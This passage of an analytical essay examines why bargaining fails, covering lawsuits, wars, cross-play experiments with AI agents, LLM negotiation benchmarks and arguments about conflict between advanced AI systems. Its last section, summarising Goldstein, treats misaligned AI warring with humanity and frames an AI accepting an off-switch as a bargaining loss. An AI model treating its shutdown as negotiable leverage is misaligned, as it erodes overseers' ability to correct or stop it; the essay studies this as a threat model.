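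By this standard, 61 per cent of plaintiffs and 24 per cent of defendants made an error. The average error cost a plaintiff $43,100 and a defendant $1.14 million. *Bad Decisions to Go to Trial*, a post on the dispute resolution blog Indisputably, adds the two rates and concludes that 85 per cent of litigants made errors. But only one side can err in each case, because an award cannot be both below the defendant's offer and above the plaintiff's higher demand. The 85 per cent is therefore the share of cases with an error, and about 42 per cent of litigants made one.

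This high rate does not show that the lawyers misjudged their cases. Suppose a defendant offers $90,000 and the plaintiff demands $100,000. The plaintiff is counted as having erred if the award is $90,000 or less, and the defendant if it is $100,000 or more. Awards are hard to predict, so one side will usually seem to have erred even if both understood the odds perfectly. The smaller the gap between offer and demand, the more likely this is.

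Before legal fees, plaintiffs gained on average by refusing the defendant's offer. The 61 per cent who did no better by refusing lost an average of $43,100, or about $26,000 when averaged over all cases. But 24 per cent won more than they had demanded, by an average of $1.14 million, or about $274,000 over all cases. Refusing was therefore worth at least $247,000 per case on average. A trial can be a reasonable gamble even for a plaintiff who ends up losing, as a war can be for the losing side.

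An award moves money from one side to the other, so the two sides together lose only the cost of the trial, which the study could not measure. The consulting firm Fulcrum Inquiry (2009) explains that data on legal fees and other trial costs are generally unavailable. The mediator Jeff Trueman adds that some of the lawyers who made "bad" decisions would try the same cases again, because they wanted more than money. Court records alone therefore give weaker evidence of misjudgement than the mock lawsuit did.

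### Counting wars and peaceful disputes

The latest release from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) records 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since the data begin in 1946. Thirteen were wars, defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in the year. Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025.

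Rustad (2026) reports in *Conflict trends* that the 65 conflicts took place in 35 countries, so most countries had none. A list of armed conflicts leaves out disputes that stayed peaceful. The Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research (HIIK) tries to record both, and its *Conflict Barometer 2025* (2026) lists 359 political conflicts, of which 138 were non-violent and 28 were full wars. HIIK counts more wars than Uppsala because its definition also considers weapons, troop numbers, refugees and destruction.

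HIIK's list includes 60 conflicts between states. If Uppsala's eight armed conflicts are all among them, about one in eight of these disputes involved fighting. The true proportion is probably lower, because quarrels that governments settle quietly are less likely to reach the list. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, so there was one armed conflict for about every 2,300 pairs. That figure understates the risk of war between countries that have a dispute, since most pairs, such as Bolivia and Botswana, have nothing to fight about.

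Neighbouring ethnic groups make a better comparison, because they usually have something to quarrel over. Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, argue that peace between such groups is far more common than large-scale violence, although journalists and scholars give the opposite impression. Fearon and Laitin found about five violent conflicts a year for every 10,000 pairs of neighbouring groups in African data for 1960 to 1979.

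Fearon and Laitin describe two equilibria that could keep this peace. In the first, each group punishes its own members for wronging outsiders, so the other group has no need to retaliate. In the second, everyone expects a quarrel between two people to spread to both groups, and fear of this makes people behave. Both are peaceful while nobody misbehaves, but in the second a single crime or misunderstanding could start a much larger conflict, so a long peace does not show that the arrangement behind it is safe.

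### What studying only wars leaves out

In *Why We Fight*, the economist Christopher Blattman makes the same point about rivals in general. He counts millions of hostile rivalries around the world, from street gangs to states, and says that all but a fraction stay nonviolent because fighting costs too much. The 80,000 Hours podcast compares his advice to medicine. Just as a doctor has to know what a healthy person looks like, anyone studying war has to look at the wars that could have happened but did not.

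Suppose 600 of 1,000 rivalries involve an overconfident leader, and 12 of those 600 turn into wars, as do 8 of the other 400. The rate of war is 2 per cent in both groups, so overconfidence makes no difference in this example. But someone who studied only the 20 wars would find an overconfident leader in 60 per cent of them and might conclude that overconfidence causes war.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose power is shifting quickly in only 50 of the 1,000 rivalries, and 5 of those 50 end in war. A shift in power appears in only a quarter of the wars, so it looks like a minor cause. Yet it raises the risk of war from 1.6 per cent to 10 per cent.

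Kiser and his colleagues looked only at cases that failed to settle. If lawyers misjudge a few cases badly and settle most of the others, mistakes will be more common in the trials than across all cases. The car and eBay data avoid this problem because they include negotiations that succeeded.

### One war, several explanations

Comparing wars with peaceful disputes can show which conditions make war more likely, but it may not explain a particular war. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, for example, is often explained by misperception. President Putin wrote in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and his army later advanced on Kyiv as if it expected little resistance. It withdrew from the area within six weeks.

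A failed plan does not prove that the planners reasoned badly. Ukraine's will to fight was hard to observe beforehand, and its government had a reason to promise fierce resistance whether or not it expected any. Private information could therefore explain the same events.

The rival explanation is a commitment problem. Ukraine was getting better weapons and moving closer to NATO, so Russia could expect to be in a weaker position later. Ukraine had little reason to trust Russian promises, because Russia had pledged in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and then seized Crimea in 2014. On this account, the two governments could have judged each other's strength correctly and still found no settlement that both believed would last.

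The length of the war somewhat supports this second view. If Powell is right, wars caused by private information should end fairly soon. By the end of 2022 both armies had shown much of what they could do, yet Uppsala University recorded at least 94,700 deaths in the war in 2025. Those who favour misperception can answer that the governments may still have disagreed about things no battle would reveal, such as how long Western countries would go on supplying weapons. A leader might also keep fighting for a third reason, which is that he or she personally bears few of the war's costs.

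*The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, Blattman's essay for the Modern War Institute, accepts that Putin's obsessions and delusions played a part in the war in Ukraine but argues that they are not enough to explain it. Russia also put pressure on Belarus, Kazakhstan and other neighbours, and few of those contests led to fighting. The comparison is useful because the same leader was involved, but Belarus and Kazakhstan were already Russian allies, so they differed from Ukraine in much more than whether Putin misjudged them.

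Older wars are also hard to classify. Fearon used July 1914 as an example of war caused by private information. getAbstract's *Avoiding War*, a review of Blattman's book, presents the same war as a commitment problem, in which Germany attacked while its rivals looked weak. To choose between these accounts, a historian would have to know what terms each government would have accepted and why it thought other terms would not hold. Larsen could estimate what car dealers would accept because he had data on many thousands of similar sales, but each war happens only once, and its leaders often have reasons to hide what they wanted.

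### How common conflict is

Whether conflict seems common depends largely on what one counts as an opportunity for it.

| Opportunity | How often conflict followed |
|---|---|
| **Used-car negotiation** | 17–24% failed although the buyer valued the car more |
| **Large American wage negotiation, 1970–1989** | About 10% led to a strike |
| **Lawsuit** | 8–20% did not settle before trial |
| **Recorded dispute between states, 2025** | About 13% involved fighting |
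| **Neighbouring ethnic groups in Africa, 1960–1979** | 0.05% of pairs a year |
| **Pair of UN members, 2025** | 0.04% |

The figures for states and ethnic groups are annual, but the relationships last for generations. At an annual risk of 0.05 per cent, about 2.5 per cent of pairs would fight at least once in fifty years; at 2 per cent, 64 per cent would. Most rivals can therefore be at peace in any given year even if most of them eventually fight. A quiet dispute can also escalate quickly. In 2025 the border conflict between Cambodia and Thailand went from the lowest level on HIIK's five-point scale to the highest.

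Sales fail more often than neighbours go to war. This is to be expected if the bargaining range is wider when the sides would lose more from conflict, but the disputes differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a proper test. The frequency of conflict is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Failed negotiations over used cars are common, but they waste at most about $1,100 per negotiation on average. The war between Russia and Ukraine was one of 65 armed conflicts in 2025, and it caused about 62 per cent of the battle-related deaths.

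## Experiments with AI agents

As in laboratory experiments, researchers who test AI agents set the payoffs, so they can tell whether a better deal was available when the agents failed to agree. They can also train two agents separately and see what happens when they first interact.

### Agents that have never met

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested AI agents in self-play, where an agent plays the partner it trained with, and in cross-play, where it plays an agent from a separate training run. Good results in self-play show only that an agent can cooperate with a partner whose habits developed alongside its own.

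They used four games, each played over many rounds. Two of these, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2, so both do best by leaving each other's coins alone.

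The other two games have several good outcomes that favour different players. One is the concert game from earlier, in which the players get 4 and 1 at Bach, 2 each at Stravinsky, and nothing if they go to different concerts. The other is a new version of the Coin Game with two coins on the grid at a time. The players can collect one coin only by stepping on it together, and one player gains more from it than the other. The second coin belongs to one of the players, who can take it alone. The players' combined payoff is highest if they always collect the shared coin, but a player that gains less from it could reasonably expect to take its own coin sometimes.

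The first learning method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), trains an agent to consider how its actions will affect what its partner learns, and includes no explicit standard of fairness. The second method is a form of tit-for-tat in which the developer chooses the standard. The agent learns one way of playing that does best by that standard, and another that hurts the opponent as much as possible. It cooperates until it detects that the opponent has departed from the cooperative plan, then punishes the opponent for a while. Stastny and colleagues trained some of these agents to maximise the total payoff, and others to maximise the total minus a penalty for inequality.

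In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the concert game and the new Coin Game, they did slightly worse than in self-play when they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse when their standards differed.

LOLA agents from different training pairs failed to coordinate in the concert game, even though nobody had given them different standards. Some pairs had learned to go to Bach and others to Stravinsky, and each pair did well by itself. But when an agent from a Bach pair met one from a Stravinsky pair, they went to different concerts. A developer who tested only in self-play would have missed this failure.

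These failures are nearly pure cases of failed equilibrium selection, because the agents had learned different equilibria of the same game. Private information can't explain the failures, since the agents knew each other's payoffs. A commitment problem can't explain those in the concert game either, since neither player gains by going to a different concert from the other.

### Checking for a different norm before punishing

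The tit-for-tat agents had a further problem in the new Coin Game, because they sometimes mistook a different standard of fairness for cheating and punished it. To address this, Stastny and colleagues built agents that they call norm-adaptive, meaning that an agent can follow different norms in different circumstances. It works as follows:

1. The agent has a list of acceptable standards and starts with one of them, chosen at random or by preference.
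2. If the opponent departs from the plan, the agent checks whether the opponent is following a different standard on the list.
3. If so, the agent does not punish. It picks again from its list and plays by whichever standard it draws.
4. If no standard on the list explains the opponent's behaviour, the agent treats it as cheating and punishes it.

If two agents each accept both standards and pick between them with equal probability after every clash, they will match half the time, so most clashes end within a round or two. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

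The table shows the agents' cross-play scores in the new Coin Game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 is the best possible result by either standard.

| First player's standard | Second player: highest total | Second player: less inequality | Second player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
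| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When a first player that maximised the total met a second player that disliked inequality, they scored only 0.12. If either player accepted both standards, the score rose to at least 0.69.

The two players also scored 0.92 when they swapped standards, so having different standards was not always harmful. The rules of the game suggest why. If the player that gains less from the shared coin dislikes inequality, it will sometimes take its own coin, and a partner that cares only about the total will punish it. If they swap standards, the player that gains less cares only about the total and accepts the shared coin. Its partner would have let it take more, and neither player does anything the other would punish.

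A stubborn opponent can exploit a flexible agent, because an agent that accepts either standard will end up following whichever one the opponent insists on.

Stastny and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, and the concert game shows why. Suppose the row player follows a norm of going to Bach, the column player follows a norm of going to Stravinsky, and each norm would be an equilibrium if both followed it. The row player can't average more than 2, which is its payoff when both follow the Stravinsky norm. If it could, it would also gain by switching to the Bach norm when both were supposed to follow the Stravinsky norm, so the Stravinsky norm would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, the column player can't average more than 1. Both would do better by tossing a coin to choose the concert.

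An agent that avoids this loss by giving way rewards the other player for insisting. If the row player goes to Stravinsky whenever the column player insists, the column player gets 2 by insisting and only 1 by going along with Bach. The row player still gains from being flexible if the column player would have insisted anyway, because it gets 2 instead of 0. Two companies deciding how flexible to make their agents are therefore in something like a game of Chicken. Each wants its own agent to be the rigid one, but both lose if both agents are rigid.

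These agents played small games in which each knew the other's payoffs, and they chose between two standards that the researchers had written. Agents could also disagree about how to resolve a disagreement over norms, which would recreate the same problem.

### Language models haggling over a price

More recent tests use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which are not trained for one particular game. Researchers use a written prompt to specify whom each model represents and what it should aim for, and the models bargain in words.

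In the simplest tests, the two sides negotiate only over price. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models bargain against a computer program in a test called TERMS-Bench. The program has a secret price limit, a degree of urgency and a manner that ranges from conciliatory to aggressive. Each model negotiated 1,800 times. In 1,200 of these negotiations, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so some price would benefit both sides. In the other 600, no price would benefit both, so the right result was no deal.

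Twelve of the 13 models agreed in at least 95 per cent of the negotiations where a deal was possible. The other model, GPT-4o-mini, missed 48 per cent of these deals. It is an older and smaller model that the researchers included for comparison. Where no deal was possible, one model made a single mistaken agreement and the others made none.

The models differed more in how much they gained than in how often they reached agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 69 per cent of the possible gain and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro 52 per cent, although Doubao agreed slightly more often. This difference is mostly in how the gain was divided, because once two sides agree on a price, any gain one side misses goes to the other.

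High agreement rates are easy to reach in this test. A mechanical rule that moved 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer reached agreement 99.9 per cent of the time, although it kept only 39 per cent of the gain. The opposing program also never commits itself to a demand, so the test cannot produce clashes in which both sides have done so.

Older models were less reliable when they bargained with each other. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models in nine simulated markets and found average deal rates between 70 and 88 per cent. Some of the bargaining was odd, as when one buyer lowered its offer from $480 to $475 and then $450, and later returned to $480 before agreeing.

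### Contracts between models from different companies

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with one another 9,840 times over a supply contract. The buyer knew what demand to expect, the seller did not, and the two negotiated a quantity and a total payment. Liang and Xu compared the results with a Bayesian equilibrium of the game, in which each side updates its beliefs correctly after every offer and makes the best reply it can.

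The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gain, before losses from delay. However, they took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Under the delay penalties specified in the prompts, this slowness used up between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gain. As with Yildiz's optimists, most of the waste came from agreeing late. Breakdowns can account for very little of it, even if a better deal existed in every one.

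Some of the agreements were mistakes that left one party worse off than no deal would have. The least capable of three tiers of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent in the middle tier and none in the top tier. A deal rate counts these contracts as successes.

Pairing models from different companies is a form of cross-play. In self-play, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. These differences affected how models from different companies split the gain. Google's most capable model got 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller, while Alibaba's got only 27 per cent as a seller.

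The agents trained by Stastny and colleagues often got nothing when their habits differed. They could not talk or propose terms, whereas the language models could reject an offer and make another. Differences between separately developed agents therefore seem much less dangerous when the agents can keep talking, at least if neither has committed itself in advance.

### Breakdowns with a better deal available

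Talking did not always help. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma3-12B, a small Google model, divide space on a road. One represented autonomous vehicles and the other human-driven ones. In each round both claimed a share, and they had a deal if the claims totalled no more than 100 per cent. After five rounds without a deal, each group got a share in proportion to its number of vehicles. Any share lost 10 per cent of its value with each round of delay.

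The agents agreed in 750 of 1,080 trials. In each of the other 330, both sides missed a better deal that was easy to find. They knew how many vehicles there were of each kind, so they could calculate the shares they would get if the talks failed. Four rounds of delay reduced the value of those shares to about 66 per cent of the original, so each side would have been 52 per cent better off agreeing to the same split in the first round.

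The prompts made a large difference. Some told an agent that its side was "self-interested, assertive, and willing to bargain aggressively" and should get as much of the road as possible. Others asked for a division that was fair to both sides.

| Instructions | Trials that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| **Both aggressive** | 31% |
| **Only the human-driven side fair** | 63% |
| **Only the autonomous side fair** | 85% |
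| **Both fair** | 99.6% |

A self-interested agent should also have wanted to settle early, since holding out reduced what it finally received. But these prompts added an instruction to behave consistently with an aggressive identity, and in the failed talks the agents often raised their demands after a hostile message. In one example, the two sides' claims added up to 105 per cent in the first round and 142 per cent in the last. An instruction like this works a little like a commitment, because the person who writes it cannot see what the other side has told its own agent.

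The agents also agreed less often when there were equal numbers of each kind of vehicle (57.5 per cent) than when one kind was more numerous (around 70 per cent). This is surprising, because with equal numbers an even split would have been an obvious focal point and would have matched what the agents got if they failed to agree. People in the laboratory usually agreed easily on equal splits.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than Gemma3-12B, negotiate over a car. The negotiations covered ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition, and between 5 and 22 per cent ended without a deal, depending on the condition.

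Here too, every breakdown was a mistake. Walking away was worth only as much to each side as the worst contract it could accept, and the two sides' ranges of acceptable terms overlapped. The buyer could pay up to $45,000 and the seller could accept as little as $25,000, so both would have done better at $35,000 than by walking away, whatever they agreed on the other terms.

*Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026) reports the worst results. Lee was mainly studying whether agents at different organisations could save money by agreeing on a shorter notation for their messages. Two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, negotiated a software purchase with five terms. Lee's program checked all 1,440 possible contracts to see whether any was acceptable to both sides. In a third of the tasks, none was, so giving up was the correct answer. In the others, giving up or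 running out of time counted as failing to find an existing deal.

The agents agreed on a notation in 121 of 135 dialogues, but on a contract in only 9. They gave up in 106, although about 70 of these had a contract that both agents could have accepted. Working out a notation did not cause the failures, because agents that used ordinary English throughout reached only one agreement in 118 dialogues. The English dialogues often ran out of turns, so some might have succeeded with more. Lee also switched off the models' ability to reason before answering.

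### Knowing what the other side wants

Agents might miss deals because they don't know what the other side values. Cosentino and colleagues tested this by giving the buyer, the seller or both a ranked summary of the other's priorities. They used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning. Halfway through the talks, more than 70 per cent of informed buyers' stated beliefs about the seller's main priorities were correct.

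Agents gained little from knowing the other side's priorities. When only the seller had this information, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the value of walking away and 1 is the ideal contract. The seller's result fell from 0.45 to 0.40. Informed sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return, when they could have, for example, asked a higher price for a warranty the buyer cared a great deal about. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

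Telling the agents to write down a concession and a demand before each offer did not improve the contracts. Some of the agents' packages made sense individually but did not fit with those the other side proposed.

An agent that concedes too much may be bad for its owner, but it does not destroy value as a breakdown does. When both sides were informed of each other's preferences, they reached more efficient contracts, but their talks did not break down less often. In one experiment, 13 per cent of talks failed when neither side was informed and 14 per cent when both were. In another, the figures were 5 and 13 per cent. The uninformed agents had the same instructions in both experiments, yet their failure rates were 13 and 5 per cent, so differences of this size could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that ignorance of the other side's preferences caused the failures.

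Zhang and colleagues also found that models do not fully act on what they know. They gave some models the correct probabilities for the other side's hidden traits, which a perfect reasoner would have worked out from its offers and messages. This closed 18 per cent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the best possible strategy, and 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the extra information. All 13 models also got less from opponents whose messages gave real clues to their manner than from those whose messages gave none. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

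### Which causes the tests isolate

The share of possible deals that the agents missed varies enormously.

| Test | Possible deals missed |
|---|---|
| **Liang and Xu** | 1.1% at most |
| **Zhang and colleagues, 12 stronger models** | 0.1–4.9% |
| **Cosentino and colleagues** | 5–22% |
| **Zhou and colleagues** | 31% |
| **Lee, with a negotiated notation** | 90% or more |

The two highest rates come from small models in tests with aggressive prompts or many terms to settle, so these results cannot show how much of the difference is due to the models and how much to the task.

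Limited reasoning is the most likely cause of many of these failures. In the road test, the agents knew the numbers of vehicles, the cost of delay and what would happen if they failed. The only important thing they didn't know was the other agent's instructions, and no plausible instructions would have made it sensible to wait five rounds for the same split. In the car test, the agents failed even when they knew each other's priorities. Private information matters more in the supply negotiations, but the equilibrium that Liang and Xu used for comparison already accounts for it, so the extra delay must have some other cause.

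The language-model tests provide little evidence about commitment problems, because the software carries out whatever the agents agree to. They also don't test what happens when the two sides start from different probabilities. Liang and Xu, for example, gave both agents a common prior by putting the same probabilities in their prompts. The cross-play experiments are still the clearest evidence on equilibrium selection, but they used much simpler agents.

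### Prompts, shared training and toy stakes

A language model's behaviour in these tests depends partly on its prompt. Liang and Xu told the agents how patient to be, and this setting accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that their design could explain. Small changes to the format also mattered. When they allowed only numerical offers, without conversation, the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 42 to 51 per cent. They also cite a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which prompting strategy was found to be a central influence on results. The 31 per cent failure rate among driving agents is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model would fail with other instructions.

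Shared training could make agents agree more easily in these experiments than they will in practice. The road and car tests each used two copies of the same model, which have identical habits and may find the same compromises natural. Models from different companies have also learned from much of the same public text, so they may share focal points that agents trained on private data would lack. But copies of the same model do not always coordinate well. In Lee's experiment, two copies of GPT-5.4 nano agreed on a notation only 23 per cent of the time, while the two pairs of different models agreed 90 and 98 per cent of the time, for reasons Lee did not establish.

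The stakes are even more artificial than in experiments with students, who take home some money. A language model loses nothing when talks collapse, and the only penalty for delay is the one written in the prompt. This could make models careless about breakdowns, or more agreeable than they would be if they were negotiating for an owner who punished bad terms.

The tests also leave out the people and software that surround an agent in commercial use. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with suppliers, and such systems often have spending rules, cost checks and human approval. Liang and Xu removed these safeguards to see how the models bargain on their own. An automatic profit check would have caught the loss-making contracts that the weaker models signed. It would not have helped the driving agents, which needed someone to tell them that they were fighting over a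 split they would get anyway.

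## Whether more capable AI systems would avoid costly conflict

A more capable system would presumably have avoided the driving agents' mistake. If such mistakes cause most conflict between AI agents, conflict should become less common as the systems improve. Clifton examines this argument in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most kinds of human work. Nobody has observed such systems in a serious dispute, so both sides of the debate rely on analysis.

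### The case for optimism

Capable AI systems might earn trust in ways that people and states cannot. In one of Clifton's examples, a system makes copies of itself and lets its rival examine them until the rival is sure what commitments the system has made, which would deal with the problem of private information. In another, two systems jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which would deal with commitment problems.

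*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that AI systems could search through more possible settlements, monitor agreements and act as mediators. Systems built from the same model may have a further reason to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that expects a similar opponent to make the same choice expects a payoff of 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. Some decision theorists accept this reasoning. Others object that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting still yields the higher payoff. Systems from different developers have less reason to expect each other to think alike.

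### How rational agents could still fight

Clifton replies by listing every way rational agents could end up with an outcome they all like less than some other outcome. The list separates conflicts that can happen in equilibrium, when the agents correctly predict each other's strategies, from conflicts that require a wrong prediction.

| Cause | Can it happen in equilibrium? | Does an efficient equilibrium exist? |
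|---|---|---|
| **Private information that a party can't or won't disclose** | Yes | No |
| **No way to commit to a settlement** | Yes | No |
| **An indivisible prize and no way to draw lots** | Yes | No |
| **Settling on a bad equilibrium** | Yes | Yes |
| **Miscoordination** | No | Yes |
| **Fear of agents that punish cooperation** | No | Yes |

Clifton thinks the last cause is implausible. FairBot is a program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. An agent might submit a program that always defects instead of FairBot if it feared that its opponent would severely punish FairBot but only defect against a program that always defects.

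Clifton argues informally that the list is complete, apart from "a few implausible edge cases". Kalai and his co-authors showed that agents without private information always have an efficient equilibrium if they can make conditional commitments and draw lots together. If no efficient equilibrium exists, such agents must lack one of these abilities. Agents with private information also have an efficient equilibrium if they can commit and can disclose that information conditionally. In every remaining case, an efficient equilibrium exists, but the agents are either playing a worse one or not in equilibrium at all.

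This argument covers only agents that maximise expected utility, meaning they always choose the action with the best average result given their beliefs. It leaves out bounded agents, including every system tested so far. It also does not distinguish a small loss from a catastrophe, a limitation Clifton acknowledges.

Agents that still disagree about the facts after sharing everything they know are harder to place on the list. Suppose two AI systems can read each other's code and make unbreakable promises, but both are so confident of winning a war that no division would satisfy both. Neither is hiding anything, and each correctly predicts that the other will fight. The theorems behind the list exclude this case by assuming that the agents agree on the payoffs or start from the same probabilities. Capable agents might resolve the disagreement by simulating the war, but only if both trusted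 the simulation.

### Obstacles on the way to transparency

Even where transparency would prevent a conflict, AI systems may not become transparent in time. Clifton points out that designing a more transparent successor could be slow and difficult, and that a system that stopped to do it might fall behind its rivals. The competing systems could agree to slow down together, but they would need some way to hold each other to the agreement, and the transparent successors were meant to provide it.

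Systems might also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine a rival's inner workings or redesign themselves. During that period they might be little better than humans at solving information and commitment problems. An optimist can answer that the period would end, and that early systems could still rely on human courts and treaties. But a war or an irreversible commitment during that period could do lasting damage.

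Limits on computation could last much longer. There may be no short description of how willing a complex society of AI systems is to fight, so a rival might have to run simulations that take a lot of computation to find out. It would also have to check that the information it received was real. However, the parties don't always need to know this much. Fey and Ramsay found that a peaceful procedure exists without verified disclosure once the combined cost of war is high enough. Computational limits should therefore matter most when that cost is low compared with the prize.

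Progress towards transparency could also increase conflict before reducing it. Clifton suggests that agents whose commitments are more credible may make threats more often, and reports that internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, supports this. Similarly, in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, fights become more frequent as commitments become more reliable, as long as they can still fail.

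### Clashes between perfectly credible agents

Two AI systems that can prove everything they know and never break a promise can still clash if they have to commit before they know each other's commitments. Because they never break a promise, the clash is also harder to undo. Building a joint successor would not remove the problem, because the two systems would first have to agree on its goals.

The optimist's best answer is that capable agents would foresee this and agree on a fallback, such as another round of bargaining, before committing to anything else.

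*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "miscoordination" more narrowly than Clifton does, only for agents that share a goal. It uses "conflict" for failures between agents whose goals partly differ, which includes most of what Clifton calls miscoordination. Better communication and reasoning should help agents that share a goal, since one can announce a plan and the others have no reason not to follow it. They can still fail when there is no time to talk. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. The two sets of rules required drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

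When goals differ, greater ability may make matters worse, because it also helps agents pursue their own interests at others' expense. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user could choose later. The report compares advanced AI systems to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight one another.

In the negotiation tests, the stronger models usually missed fewer deals, which is some evidence against this pessimism. But their opponents had made no binding commitments, so the tests don't cover the case that worries Clifton most.

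### Preferences that favour conflict

The agents discussed so far have had no liking for conflict, but Clifton also considers conflict-prone preferences, which make fighting more attractive. A spiteful agent gains from another's losses, and a risk-seeking agent likes the gamble of fighting. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Two unforgiving agents that want different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

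Spite narrows the bargaining range. In the $100 dispute, war leaves each side with $30. Suppose that for each side, a dollar in the other's hands is as bad as losing 50 cents of its own. An even split is then worth $50 − $25 = $25 to each side, and war is worth $30 − $15 = $15. Each side now needs about $43 to settle instead of $30, so the bargaining range shrinks from $40 to about $13. If each side dislikes a dollar going to the other as much as it values a dollar of its own, even an equal split is no better than war.

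Clifton thinks an AI system would probably see some downside to conflict. Preferences that only make conflict seem less bad are still dangerous, because they narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to conflict. Bluffing, broken promises or wrong guesses are then more likely to prevent a settlement.

Training could produce spiteful preferences without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains two agents together and keeps whichever scores higher. If an agent can give up 1 point to reduce its rival's score by 3, doing so gains it 2 points relative to the rival, so selection favours agents that do it. Evolutionary theorists have proposed similar explanations for spite in nature. Selection for spite should be weaker when a hundred agents compete, because harming one rival barely changes an agent's rank.

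An AI system that learns from people could also mistake their errors for preferences. Negotiators often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for their own. A system that tried to infer their preferences from their behaviour might take this error for spite.

Given how training works, either route could produce such preferences, but a system would not necessarily keep them after training. An agent might instead learn to harm rivals only in contests where doing so helps it win.

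### When each agent serves its principal

Aligning an AI system means getting it to do what its principal wants. This should prevent a system from being spiteful when its principal is not. But as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out, alignment does not prevent conflict between agents whose principals have different interests. Two companies may each have an AI negotiator that does exactly what the company wants and still end up in a ruinous price war or lawsuit.

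*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that agents faithful to different people would act on their disagreements too fast for any existing human procedure to resolve them, so conflicts would likely get out of control. The essay concludes that people must settle these disputes themselves through democratic procedures, because no AI system would have everyone's support.

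That conclusion is too strong. Companies and states already accept unelected arbitrators, and principals could require their agents to wait for approval before doing anything irreversible. But a principal who requires approval may lose out to one who does not, so the concern about speed remains.

An aligned agent will start a fight that its principal would reject only if two things go wrong. First, the agent lacks a skill it needs to avoid the fight, or misunderstands what its principal wants, such as how much risk to accept for better terms. Second, it doesn't consult the principal, or consults them without either of them discovering the mistake. Alignment is therefore enough to prevent such fights if the agent has the necessary skills and understands its principal, or if it can always ask in time and get a sound answer.

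An agent may ask its principal for guidance too late if the dispute moves quickly or the agent has already bound itself. The principal may also answer poorly if it relies on bad advice from AI systems. Aligned systems could help people work out how to bargain safely, but only if they do so before the important commitments are made.

Agents that consult their principals can still get into fights that both principals regret. Each principal may approve a firm demand because they reasonably expect the other to give way. The agents then faithfully press those demands and end up in conflict, like two players in Chicken who both refuse to swerve.

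### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems whose goals conflict with humanity's. He considers systems with roughly human-level power, because much weaker ones would pose little threat and much stronger ones would have as little reason to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ants. He argues that the common causes of war would be unusually strong in this case.

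AI systems and people might disagree about who would win a war between them. No such war has ever happened, and AI benchmark scores are of little use in estimating the odds of victory. Goldstein recognises that this lack of evidence alone would not make the two sides disagree, because both could be equally unsure. But he expects them to analyse evidence differently, and thinks that people who see AI only as an obedient tool may assume they cannot lose.

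The balance of power would also keep shifting. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers use more data and computing power, and they may come to improve themselves. Humanity would then be like a declining state that expects worse terms later. Some of the most obvious compromises would shift power too. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AI systems in every later negotiation, while letting them improve themselves would weaken humans in those negotiations.

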